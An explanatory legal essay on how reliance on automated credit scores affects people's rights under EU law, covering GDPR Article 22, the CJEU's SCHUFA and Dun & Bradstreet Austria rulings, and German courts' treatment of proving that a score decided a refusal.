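# Reliance on automated scores as a measure of risk to people's rights

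## What does it mean to rely on an automated score, and why does it matter for rights?

An automated score is a number or category that a computer assigns to a person to predict how they will behave. Banks use credit scores to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and some courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Immigration offices, benefit agencies and employers also use scores. A score affects a person mainly through the decisions others base on it, such as when a bank refuses a loan, a judge orders detention or an agency stops a payment. The risk to the person's rights therefore depends partly on how much weight the decision-maker gives the score. EU law has developed this idea furthest, mostly in disputes about credit and through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

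### From personal data to a refusal

Suppose a woman called Ana applies on a bank's website for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The bank sends her name, address and date of birth to a credit reference agency, which collects financial data on people and sells scores to lenders, shops and landlords. The agency already has a file on her, which includes an old loan she repaid and two card payments she missed four years ago. Its statistical model compares her file with those of past borrowers and estimates how likely someone with such a record is to repay. The agency then sends the bank a score of 61 out of 100.

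In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) calls this stage profile generation, which means inferring characteristics about a person, and separates it from profile application, which means treating the person in light of those characteristics. Ana's refusal belongs to profile application. Her bank set a cut-off of 65 because its managers judged that below this level unpaid loans would cost the bank all the interest it earned. A bank willing to take more risk might have chosen 60 and lent her the money. Her score of 61 led to a refusal only because people had picked a cut-off and decided what would happen to applicants below it.

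Banks can use the score very differently. At one, software compares Ana's 61 with the cutoff of 65 and emails a refusal, and no employee ever sees the application. At another, a loan officer receives the score together with Ana's payslips and her note that she missed the payments while she was in hospital. The officer weighs all of it and may well lend. A third bank receives scores as part of a software package but lends on income alone, so nobody looks at hers. At a fourth, a loan officer also makes the decision, but opens the file, sees a score below the cutoff and clicks "refuse" ten seconds later. A person formally made that decision, but Ana's chances were no better than with the software.

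*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses nearly the same example. When a bank employee decides with the help of a computer's credit assessment, the decision is only partly automated, but many of the discrimination risks resemble those of full automation. People may follow a computer's recommendation because it looks rational or because following it shields them from blame. Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

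### Reliance, agreement and trust

Credit scoring is a form of profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Profiling need not lead to a decision. When it does, reliance is the extent to which a different score would have changed the outcome for the person.

We can apply the definition to Ana by changing her score from 61 to 75 and keeping the rest of her application the same. The bank with the automatic cut-off would now lend to her instead of refusing, so its reliance is total. The bank that lends on income alone would make the same decision as before, so its reliance is zero. The careful loan officer's reliance depends on the case, because the officer might have approved the loan at either score based on her payslips, or might have approved it only with the extra 14 points.

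Agreement with a score is easier to observe than reliance on it, but also easier to misread. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the score's recommendation, whatever the reason. If the score recommends approving 90 of 100 applicants, an officer who approves everyone without looking at the scores will agree with it 90% of the time without relying on it at all. The other ten approvals count as overrides, which are decisions that depart from the recommendation, even though the officer didn't know what the score recommended.

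Trusting a score means believing it is accurate, which is different from relying on it. An officer may think the score is inaccurate and still follow it, because every override requires a written justification and a manager's signature. Another officer may trust the score but work for a bank whose rules keep it out of the decision. Applicants are affected by reliance rather than trust, so a survey of how much staff trust a system is weak evidence about the risk to customers. Reliance is also harder to observe than trust, because no single file records what the officer would have done if the score had been different.

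### What the risk depends on

The expected harm from a score depends on how often the score is wrong, how closely the decision follows it, how severe the outcome is, and how easily someone can reverse that outcome. Suppose 1,000 applicants would all repay, but a model wrongly places 80 of them below the cut-off. A bank that follows the score automatically will refuse all 80. If loan officers see further evidence and approve half of them, the number of wrongful refusals falls to 40. If the bank ignores the score, the score causes no wrongful refusals, though the officers will make mistakes of their own.

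The same arithmetic shows why reliance is only one part of the risk. A better model that misclassifies 20 people with nobody checking it does less damage than the older model does with reviewers. The harm also depends on how severe each error is and whether it can be reversed. A month in detention can't be undone. A refused car loan is a nuisance if another bank will lend next week, but if every lender in town buys the same score from the same agency, the next bank will refuse too.

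An organisation can rely on a score even when it says that the score doesn't decide anything. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Officers scrutinised the higher-risk applicants more closely. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. If closer scrutiny led officers to refuse anyone who would have received a visa under the lighter check, that person's outcome depended on the rating, even though an officer made the decision. The full details of the algorithm remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many people this affected.

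Palmiotto's other example, which concerns the severity of harm, is the Dutch system for assessing risk in childcare benefits. It did not make the final decision either, but thousands of families fell into debt after accusations that followed from its risk assessments, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. Repaying the money would not restore the years those families lost. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

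### The rights at stake

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a right of its own (Article 8), separate from the older right to private life (Article 7). Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that data protection, unlike private life, is about whether organisations use data fairly and with due process. The Charter also gives people the right to access data about them and have errors corrected. A credit agency can breach these rules before any lender relies on its score, for instance by keeping a false record of a missed payment, but how much that record harms the person depends on how far lenders rely on the score.

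Automated scores can threaten the right to non-discrimination because a model can reproduce the prejudice in its data. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its own past admissions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors had evidently done before. Some unfair sorting also falls outside discrimination law, since most statutes cover only listed characteristics such as skin colour, and a model can sort people into new categories that match none of them.

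The right to a fair hearing applies most plainly to courts and, in other forms, to public authorities. A bank is not a tribunal, but a customer who explains her hospital stay to an employee who can't change the result has not had a hearing in any useful sense. Access to essential services is less clearly defined as a right, since EU law gives nobody a general entitlement to a loan. But scores can keep people from getting credit, housing assistance, pensions or unemployment benefit, and exclusion from these can do more damage than many breaches of better-defined rights.

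Bygrave argues that being judged by a machine can, in some circumstances, insult a person's dignity even when the judgement does them no material harm. On that view, heavy reliance on a score would need a justification even if the score were perfectly accurate.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR's chapter on *Rights of the data subject* gives people a right against any decision that has serious effects on them and is "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Article 22 therefore has three conditions:

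- There must be a decision about an individual. Bygrave, writing about an earlier version of the rule, reads the word broadly, as a stance towards a person that its maker is likely to act on. Labelling it "advice" does not take it outside the rule.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing.
- It must have legal effects, as the denial of a state pension does, or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

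Although the article speaks of a "right", most scholars read it as a prohibition, which binds the bank whether or not Ana objects. It makes exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must provide safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. An organisation may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, in these decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest. It must also tell people that it decides automatically, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

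A bank can often let software alone refuse Ana, provided that it gives her these rights. If the bank's process falls outside Article 22, the GDPR's general rules still cover her data, but she loses the special protections. Her protection therefore depends heavily on the article's conditions, particularly the word "solely".

Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several national governments wanted to keep the prohibition, and a compromise text of April 2026 does so, according to *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) from the Council of the EU, where the governments sit. A further draft in May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus*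 (2026), would loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even where a human could have taken it. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom, which kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, has already replaced Article 22 with four new articles.

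### An old rule and the word "solely"

The idea goes back to a French data protection law of 1978. As Bygrave quotes it, the law barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private companies could use this processing, but they could not base such decisions solely on it.

When the European Commission proposed an EU-wide version in 1990, it cited people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them and the danger that institutions would judge them by their "data shadow" alone. In its commentary on the 1992 draft, the Commission also warned that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate responsibility. It wrote that a lender could approve loans on a credit score alone, but after a negative score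 it should protect the applicant, for example by postponing the final answer until a person had studied the case.

The rule became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Member states had to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for example their creditworthiness. Belgium turned this into a prohibition, while Norway, which is outside the EU, left it to individuals to object. Almost nobody used the right, and Zuiderveen Borgesius calls the provision a "dead letter". Bygrave compared it to a house of cards, because it did not apply if any one of several vague conditions was not met. Compliance with the Directive as a whole was also poor, which Hoofnagle and colleagues attribute to fines too small to worry a company.

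The requirement that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing was the easiest condition to avoid. Read with complete strictness, the word would exempt every decision, because people write the software. Bygrave rejected that reading and proposed that a decision is solely automated when no person exercises "any real influence" on the outcome, even if someone formally adopts it. This fits the 1992 commentary, which described the target as the strict application of the system's results. But if a loan officer stands between the score and the refusal, the decision does not seem solely automated in the ordinary sense, and a lender could argue that Article 22 does not apply. Guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, titled *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, defined "solely" as excluding any human influence on the outcome, and put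 a process outside the rule if someone "weighs up and interprets the result" before applying it.

Much then depends on whether the officer really considers the application. EU regulators tried to rule out token review, in which a person signs off on a result with no real chance of changing it. According to Palmiotto, the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) require a reviewer with the authority and competence to influence the result. But applicants can't tell from the bank's letter how carefully the officer reviewed their case. The division of labour in credit made matters worse for them, because the agency could say it only supplied a number and the bank could say its employee made the decision. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that gap in its judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA by treating the score itself as a decision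 when the lender draws strongly on it.

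## Why did the EU's top court treat a credit score as a decision?

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit reference agency, had sent the lender unfavourable information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. In July 2018 SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, and in August it sent two letters describing its method in general terms. It would not tell her which information went into the score or how much each item counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts and that it gave them no recommendation for or against anyone.

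OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. In June 2020 the commissioner declined to act because nothing showed that SCHUFA had broken the conditions German law sets for credit scoring. OQ then sued the state in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

Her claim depended on who had made the decision. The GDPR's duty to explain the logic of an automated decision falls on the organisation that made it, so if SCHUFA had made one, it owed OQ a fuller explanation than two general letters. In October 2021 the Wiesbaden judges paused the case and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, whether an agency's score is already a decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU ruled that it is in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023.

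### What the German judges believed about lending

In their order to the CJEU, the Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2021), the judges conceded that they were arguing against the usual view among lawyers, which is that Article 22 does not directly cover credit agencies. The GDPR distinguishes between processing data and making a decision based on that processing, which implies that the decision comes after the processing. On this view, SCHUFA processes the data and the bank makes the decision.

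The judges accepted that a bank could in theory depart from the score, but they thought that in practice the score settled the matter. A bank might refuse someone with a good score because she had no collateral or it doubted the investment she wanted to finance. But a poor score would lead to refusal in almost all cases, at least in consumer credit, even where the investment otherwise looked worthwhile. The judges based this on the experience of data protection supervisors. It describes consumer lending in general, and the rest of the case depends on it.

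### How the Court applied the three conditions

The CJEU listed the three conditions in Article 22 in paragraph 43 of its judgment. It began with "decision", which the GDPR does not define. The Court reasoned that the article covers acts that significantly affect people as well as acts with legal force, and that, according to the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure" (paragraphs 44 to 46). It concluded that "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

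Priit Pikamäe, the Advocate General in the case, had reached the same result in March 2023. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate. A commentary on his Opinion, published on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, objected that a missing definition is no reason to read a word broadly. Pikamäe had also said that a decision, unlike a recommendation, must be binding, without making clear how a score binds anybody. The criticism is fair as far as the wording goes, since a number on its own doesn't look much like a decision. It starts to resemble one only because of what the bank does with it.

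The Court dealt with the "solely" condition in one paragraph (47). Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from the Wiesbaden court described it as automated, so the condition was met. What a loan officer did afterwards did not affect this finding. The bank with the ten-second click can argue that a person made its refusal, but the agency can't rely on that argument because nobody took part in calculating Ana's score of 61.

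The Court considered reliance on the score only under the third condition, that the effects must be legal or similarly significant. In paragraph 48 it adopted the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and inferred that the score itself significantly affected the applicant. It held in paragraph 50 that calculating a score is itself a decision where the score "plays a determining role" in granting credit. Ana's score of 61 would therefore be a decision if the bank's software applied a cut-off or its officer simply followed the score, but not at the bank that lends on income alone. The judgment offers little help with the case in between, where a careful loan officer reads her payslips.

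Nathan Genicot finds the order of this reasoning curious in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Pikamäe considered whether the score determined the outcome when he was identifying the decision, whereas the Court considered it when assessing the effects. Both approaches give the same result on OQ's facts. The Court's approach has the practical advantage that no one has to identify a single "real" decision, since the agency's score and the bank's refusal could each be one.

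According to Silveira's *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2023), Pikamäe also thought that a negative score could itself restrict a person's freedoms or stigmatise her, and so affect her from the moment of scoring. The Court did not take up this argument. It found a significant effect only because lenders acted on the score, so its ruling depends on their reliance.

### The gap between agency and bank

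The CJEU supported its reading by considering what would happen if scoring were mere preparation and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision (paragraphs 61 to 63). The agency could decline to explain its calculation on the ground that it had made no automated decision, and the bank could not explain it either because it generally does not have the information. Scoring would also escape the safeguards in Article 22, despite its effect on the applicant. The Court saw a risk of "circumventing" the article and a "lacuna in legal protection".

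The GDPR also gives people a right to object to profiling, but the Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden had already explained why that is not enough. Applicants usually learn of their score only after a lender has turned them down, and by then an objection can affect only future processing.

The datenrecht.ch commentary argues that there is no gap, because the GDPR contains no exception for a company that cannot explain its decisions. A bank that decides automatically must therefore get the information from the agency, and the threat of a fine would be reason enough to write this into the contract. This answer works well for the bank whose software sends out the refusals, but poorly for the bank with the ten-second click, which can deny that Article 22 applies to it at all. The Court's concern about circumvention applies to this second bank, and it seems the stronger half of the Court's argument.

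The same commentary makes a better point about remedies. If Ana can demand human review only from the agency, the most she can win is a new score, when she wanted the loan. This is somewhat less of a problem if the bank nearly always follows the score, because it will probably lend to her once her score rises above the cut-off, provided there is no other obstacle. But an agency employee can hardly take account of her hospital stay if the model has no input for it, and a corrected score does not oblige the bank to reopen her file. She would need rights against both companies. The judgment does not rule this out, since the Court left open whether Article 22 might also cover the lender's own act.

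### A prohibition, and the ways around it

In paragraph 52, the CJEU also confirmed the majority view that Article 22 is a prohibition. Companies can still lawfully make automated decisions under its exceptions, and the duty to inform people about automated decisions makes sense in those cases. This answers the objection from datenrecht.ch that a prohibition would make the duty meaningless because companies would have to describe something they may not do.

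If an agency's customers draw strongly on its scores, calculating a score is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies. One exception covers decisions authorised by law, and for this SCHUFA could point to section 31 of the German data protection act. The section requires a recognised statistical method and demonstrably relevant data, forbids scores based on addresses alone, and limits which unpaid debts can count. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that this was enough, because the section regulates the use of a score and does not mention its calculation. Pikamäe thought the section incompatible with the GDPR.

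The CJEU left that question to the German court, but it said such a law must require measures that minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and must give people at least the rights, such as human intervention, that they have under the other two exceptions. The law must also comply with the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing, and a legislature cannot fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and individuals. If section 31 failed these tests, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would automatically breach the prohibition (paragraph 71).

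Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, a paper for the think tank cep, describes two ways agencies and lenders can respond. They can rely on an exception, for example by having customers order their own scores and so consent to the scoring, or they can stop the score from deciding the outcome. An agency might forbid lenders by contract to use the score as the sole or main basis for a decision, and lenders would then have to collect payslips and other evidence. Some German data protection experts called the judgment a Pyrrhic victory for consumers, most of whom had been happy with quick approval in online shops. Hoffmann points out that it also lets people with poor scores prove their creditworthiness in other ways before they are refused rather than after.

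According to Hoffmann, SCHUFA announced that its scores were important to its customers but as a rule not the only decisive factor, and that the great majority of customers could carry on as before. But the Court asked whether a score plays a determining role, which it can do even when the lender considers other factors. The Wiesbaden judges gave the example of an applicant who has a good score but no collateral. The lender considers more than the score in her case, but an applicant with a bad score still has almost no chance of getting a loan.

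### What the agency has to explain

OQ had wanted to know how SCHUFA arrived at her score. Pikamäe thought that an agency had to explain its method and the reasons for a result in sufficient detail. According to the CJEU's press release on his Opinion, *Advocate General Pikamäe* (2023), this generally meant naming the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". The judgment of December 2023 established that people have a right to this kind of information from the agency, but the Court did not specify what the information must include until February 2025, in a case from Vienna.

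A mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency went to court, citing trade secrets. It lost in 2019. The agency had told CK only one thing about its method, that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the court's decision, but the city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although it had added nothing since losing the case. The information CK received also included a score showing very good credit standing, which conflicted with the assessment behind the refusal.

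The Viennese court that heard CK's next challenge asked an expert what a proper explanation would contain. The expert said the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check this information.

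The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" so that they can express their view and contest the decision. The agency must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula nor an account of every step in the calculation is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

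Ana's agency might tell her that she would have scored 70 without the two missed payments. That would be useful, especially if one of them was the agency's mistake. But she still wouldn't know whether 70 was enough for the loan, because the bank set the cut-off and the agency may not know what it is. The agency's explanation covers how her data produced the score, not how the bank relied on the score to refuse her. She also couldn't easily check that the agency was telling the truth about its model. CK had good reason to wonder whether her agency was. The Court held that CK was entitled to see the credit profile the phone company had acted on, and that the agency had to explain any difference between this profile and the flattering result it had sent her.

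The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. The two general letters and the reference to secrecy that OQ received in 2018 would not be enough today if lenders drew strongly on her score.

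### Duties that depend on the lender

Most critics of the SCHUFA ruling complain that an agency's duties now depend on things it does not control. The bank decides whether anyone looks at further evidence and what happens to applicants with low scores. According to datenrecht.ch, the agency often will not know the bank's internal rules, yet it could face penalties because of them. Hoffmann finds it somewhat strange that SCHUFA's scores fall under the prohibition only once they are so good that its customers rely on them completely.

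Genicot's Verfassungsblog commentary adds that an agency must tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how a buyer will use the score. A buyer may treat the score as a cut-off or weigh it with other factors. Some buyers are employers or insurers, which may use it in other ways.

Agencies do have some control over how lenders use their scores. They choose their customers and write the contracts, so they can ask how a lender uses the score and set conditions, though a lender can agree to these and still let its officers follow the score without real review. Pikamäe's version of the test would also have made an agency's position easier to predict. According to the CJEU press release, he required that the lender draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", and an agency that supplies much of a country's lending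 market can be expected to know how lenders there usually use scores. The Court left these words out of its ruling, but the difference may be small because its factual finding was about how banks generally behave.

Genicot proposes a more radical solution: treating every score from a credit agency as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a person's score for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered it, regardless of how the score is later used. This seems sensible for the information duties, because explaining a score that nobody relied on takes little effort. It works less well for the prohibition, because an agency would need consent, a contract or a special law even for a score that harmed no one because the bank never opened it. But Article 22 triggers both the prohibition and the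 special information duties, so a court that extends one extends the other.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not examine for itself whether banks relied on SCHUFA's scores. It wrote in paragraph 48 that this was apparent "from the very wording" of the question it had received. In this procedure, the national court finds the facts and the CJEU interprets the law, so paragraph 48 is not independent evidence of what German banks do. The CJEU ruled that a score is a decision where the lender draws strongly on it. Silveira reports that Pikamäe also regarded the extent to which a bank is bound by the score as a question of fact that national courts are better placed to answer. If the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks do draw strongly on the scores was wrong, the CJEU's interpretation still stands but does not apply to SCHUFA.

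The lack of a threshold is harder to defend. The Court used three expressions, "draws strongly", "determining role" and "almost all cases", without explaining how they relate. Other language versions don't help much. The German version has *maßgeblich*, which can mean anything from "significant" to "decisive", while in the Dutch translation of the question the lender bases its decision "mainly" (*hoofdzakelijk*) on the score. Hoffmann asks how much other evidence a lender must consider before the score stops being decisive, and how the lender could document this. She expects more lawsuits before these questions are answered. Before the judgment, Silveira warned that adopting the phrases "consistent practice" or "draws strongly" could weaken the ruling, and the Court adopted the second.

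A percentage would have been clearer than "almost all cases", but it might not have measured how often the score changes the outcome. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with scores below the cut-off. The first refuses 980, including 900 from people who earn too little to get the loan at any score. The second refuses 600, including 500 from people who would have got the loan with a better score. "Almost all cases" describes only the first bank, even though the score changed 80 outcomes there and 500 at the second. The Wiesbaden judges partly addressed this by adding that banks refuse people with low scores even when the investment looks worthwhile, which compares applicants who differ mainly in their scores. The CJEU kept the phrase "almost all cases" but left out this comparison.

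The uncertainty extends beyond credit. Genicot thinks the ruling matters wherever one organisation produces a score or profile and another uses it, and Hoffmann believes the reasoning may extend to AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared such systems with credit agencies on the day of the judgment. In each case, someone will have to establish how heavily the decision-maker relied on the output. An applicant in OQ's position has to argue this about a lender whose files she has never seen, and courts in Germany and Austria have since had to decide what such applicants must prove.

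## How can a refused customer prove that the score decided the outcome?

A refused customer has a right to an explanation from the agency only if the lender drew strongly on its score. She doesn't know whether an employee opened her file, what the cut-off score was, or whether the lender would have refused her anyway because of her income. Only the lender has this information, and the agency she is suing says that it doesn't make the decision.

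German civil courts usually require claimants to set out the facts that support their claim and to prove any that the other side disputes. Applied strictly, this rule lets the agency win whenever the lender does not say whether the score decided the outcome. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* notes that the SCHUFA judgment left national courts to settle this point case by case. In 2025, German courts settled it in opposite ways.

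### Bayreuth: reliance presumed from payment

Between December 2022 and October 2023, a woman applied to several lenders for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused her. When she sued SCHUFA, it argued that she had to prove for each lender that the score had been decisive. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court (Landgericht, or LG) held that a lender that pays for SCHUFA's scores can be presumed to rely strongly on them. SCHUFA could rebut the presumption, but it offered no evidence of how lenders decide. The court found it hard to understand how SCHUFA could call its own service unimportant to the companies that buy it.

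The court also applied prima facie proof to bad scores. This rule of German evidence law lets judges infer a fact from the typical course of events. The court thought it would be "highly unusual" for anyone in a largely automated, high-volume business to review a refusal individually after an unfavourable report. For large loans, however, it thought lenders would probably treat even a good report as one criterion among several.

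The woman still had to show that each lender had refused her. The court went through SCHUFA's list of inquiries with her, leaving out those that SCHUFA had answered without a score. The excluded inquiries included one from her own bank, so that bank's refusal did not count. Nineteen inquiries remained. Some of the lenders behind them had given no reason for refusing her, and others had pointed to her score. SCHUFA replied only that it did not know whether the refusals had happened. The court doubted that SCHUFA could give that answer, since it had a contract with each of these lenders and could have asked them.

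The court ordered SCHUFA to explain its scores for all 19 inquiries and to pay the woman €3,000 for the sense of powerlessness she described. It accepted that a lawful procedure might well have led to the same refusals.

The inference from the fact that lenders pay for scores is the weaker part of this reasoning. A lender that buys 1,000 scores may change its mind about only 50 applicants and still find the scores worth the price. Payment shows that a score is useful, but not that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The inference from mass business is better because it concerns how lenders handle small applications, although the court heard only the claimant on this point.

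### Nuremberg and Munich: proof for every refusal

Two higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte, or OLG) demanded much more. Both did so in notice orders, in which appeal judges tell a party that they intend to dismiss the appeal as hopeless.

The man in the Nuremberg case had two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors. In July 2022 the agency had told three lenders that he had a less than 4% probability of paying. He argued that people with such scores don't get credit. The judges agreed in OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that his chances of getting credit were often poor, but they did not accept that the score was the reason. A lender also receives the defaults and the register entry, which are more informative about him than a statistical estimate. It must also look at his income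 and assets, which the agency doesn't know. For the two refusals he relied on most, an overdraft and a property loan, the agency said it had sent the defaults and the register entry without a score.

If a bank refuses everyone in the debtors' register, a better score would not have helped a customer listed there, so the bank's reliance on the score is zero in that case. The customer can still have a false entry in the register corrected, but an explanation of the score would not help them get the loan.

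The judges were less convincing when they said that available income would also be the main consideration for a phone contract. They cited no evidence about phone companies, and in Vienna a phone company had refused CK a contract after an automated credit assessment.

The Munich claimant had a weaker case, because he wanted to stop automated scoring altogether and could not name any contract that had fallen through. According to OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), he would have had to prove that lenders relied decisively on the score in every credit decision about him. The judges doubted that lenders did so even in most cases, because German law also requires them to consider income, assets and security. They added that an online shop that receives a bad report on a customer will hardly ever refuse the sale, and will at most insist on payment in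 advance.

In 2024 a court in Leipzig had gone to the other extreme and held that the mere danger of decisive reliance was enough. OLG Nürnberg objected that this would make the CJEU's test meaningless, since no agency can rule out that some lender follows its scores. The objection is right, but it doesn't settle who should have to produce the evidence. OLG Nürnberg excused the agency because it sees no more of a lender's process than the customer does. LG Bayreuth replied that the agency can ask its own contractual partners. That view seems better, because a lender has no commercial reason to answer a customer who asks.

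### The presumption from Karlsruhe

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases against SCHUFA with nearly identical reasoning. The lawyer Pfitzer (2026) gives the fullest account in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, which describes case I ZR 227/25. SCHUFA had sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed to companies in the previous twelve months. The scores sent to one bank put his probability of payment at between 2.13% and 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why they varied. The Higher Regional Court (OLG) in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to explain how it weighted the most influential criteria, and considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him.

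The BGH disagreed with the Dresden court on that point. It applied the CJEU's test, under which the company that received the score must have drawn strongly on it, and required the customer to prove this. However, none of the three parties involved has all the information, so her right would be of little practical use without help. EU law requires national courts to make EU rights enforceable in practice, and the BGH relied on this to justify a presumption in her favour.

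The customer must show that the agency sent a score to a company, and that this company or one affiliated with it made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the decision was essentially due to the score, and the agency has to cast doubt on that presumption. The BGH expressly rejected the stricter standards of the higher regional courts in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart. It also rejected the argument based on lenders' statutory duty to check creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

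A refusal soon after a score check is weak evidence by itself that the score decided the outcome. Suppose a phone company checks everyone's score and refuses 100 people, 60 because of the score, 25 because they owe it money from an old contract and 15 because they failed an identity check. All 100 can invoke the presumption that the score was the reason, and it is wrong for 40 of them. The rule is still defensible, because the phone company can identify those 40 from its own records, which the agency can request, while the other 60 have no way of finding out for themselves why they were refused.

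### How an agency might answer

In German practice, the agency can shake the factual presumption with concrete facts that make another cause a serious possibility, which is easier than proving the opposite. The customer must then prove reliance on the score after all. The lawyer Hubrig (2026) writes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that the burden of proof is reversed, which slightly overstates the customer's position.

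Agencies will probably try the arguments that succeeded in Nuremberg. A lender's record that it refuses everyone in the debtors' register would be strong evidence against a customer who appears there. A statement that lenders generally consider income would be much weaker because, as the BGH said of the statutory duty, it describes what lenders are supposed to do.

Contract terms raise the same difficulty. SCHUFA told the Bayreuth court that its contracts barred customers from any further automated processing of scores. The Nuremberg judges thought that an agency could trust a lender's promise not to decide solely on the score until it had reason to doubt the promise. OLG München recommended such promises as a way for agencies to stay outside Article 22.

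But a lender can keep such a promise and still let the score play the determining role. If the agency may trust the promise until it learns otherwise, it has little reason to check. A more useful clause would require lenders to record the reason for each refusal and give it to the agency on request, which would help the agency rebut false claims and concede true ones.

### Ana applies for a phone contract

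Suppose Ana lives in Germany and applies for a phone contract at €30 a month. The phone company asks the agency for a score on 3 March and refuses her on 4 March without giving a reason. Under the BGH's rule, her claim against the agency would proceed roughly as follows.

1. She asks the agency for a copy of her data, which she can do without having suffered any harm. The list of recent inquiries shows that the phone company received a score of 61 on 3 March. If the agency had sent only the entry about her missed payments, her claim to an explanation of a score would end here.

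2. She proves the refusal with the phone company's email. If an employee had turned her down in a shop, she would need a note of the conversation or a witness, or would have to testify herself. The Bayreuth court believed the claimant's own account, which matched SCHUFA's list of inquiries.

3. She points to the dates. One day between the score and the refusal is plainly close enough. A gap of three months would be harder to call close, since much else could have happened in the meantime.

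4. The court now presumes that the refusal was essentially due to the score. Ana doesn't have to know the phone company's cut-off or show that software sent the email.

5. The agency asks the phone company why it refused her. If the records show that she still owed €200 from an earlier contract and that the company never accepts such customers, the presumption is probably gone. If the company answers only that it takes "various factors" into account, the presumption should stand.

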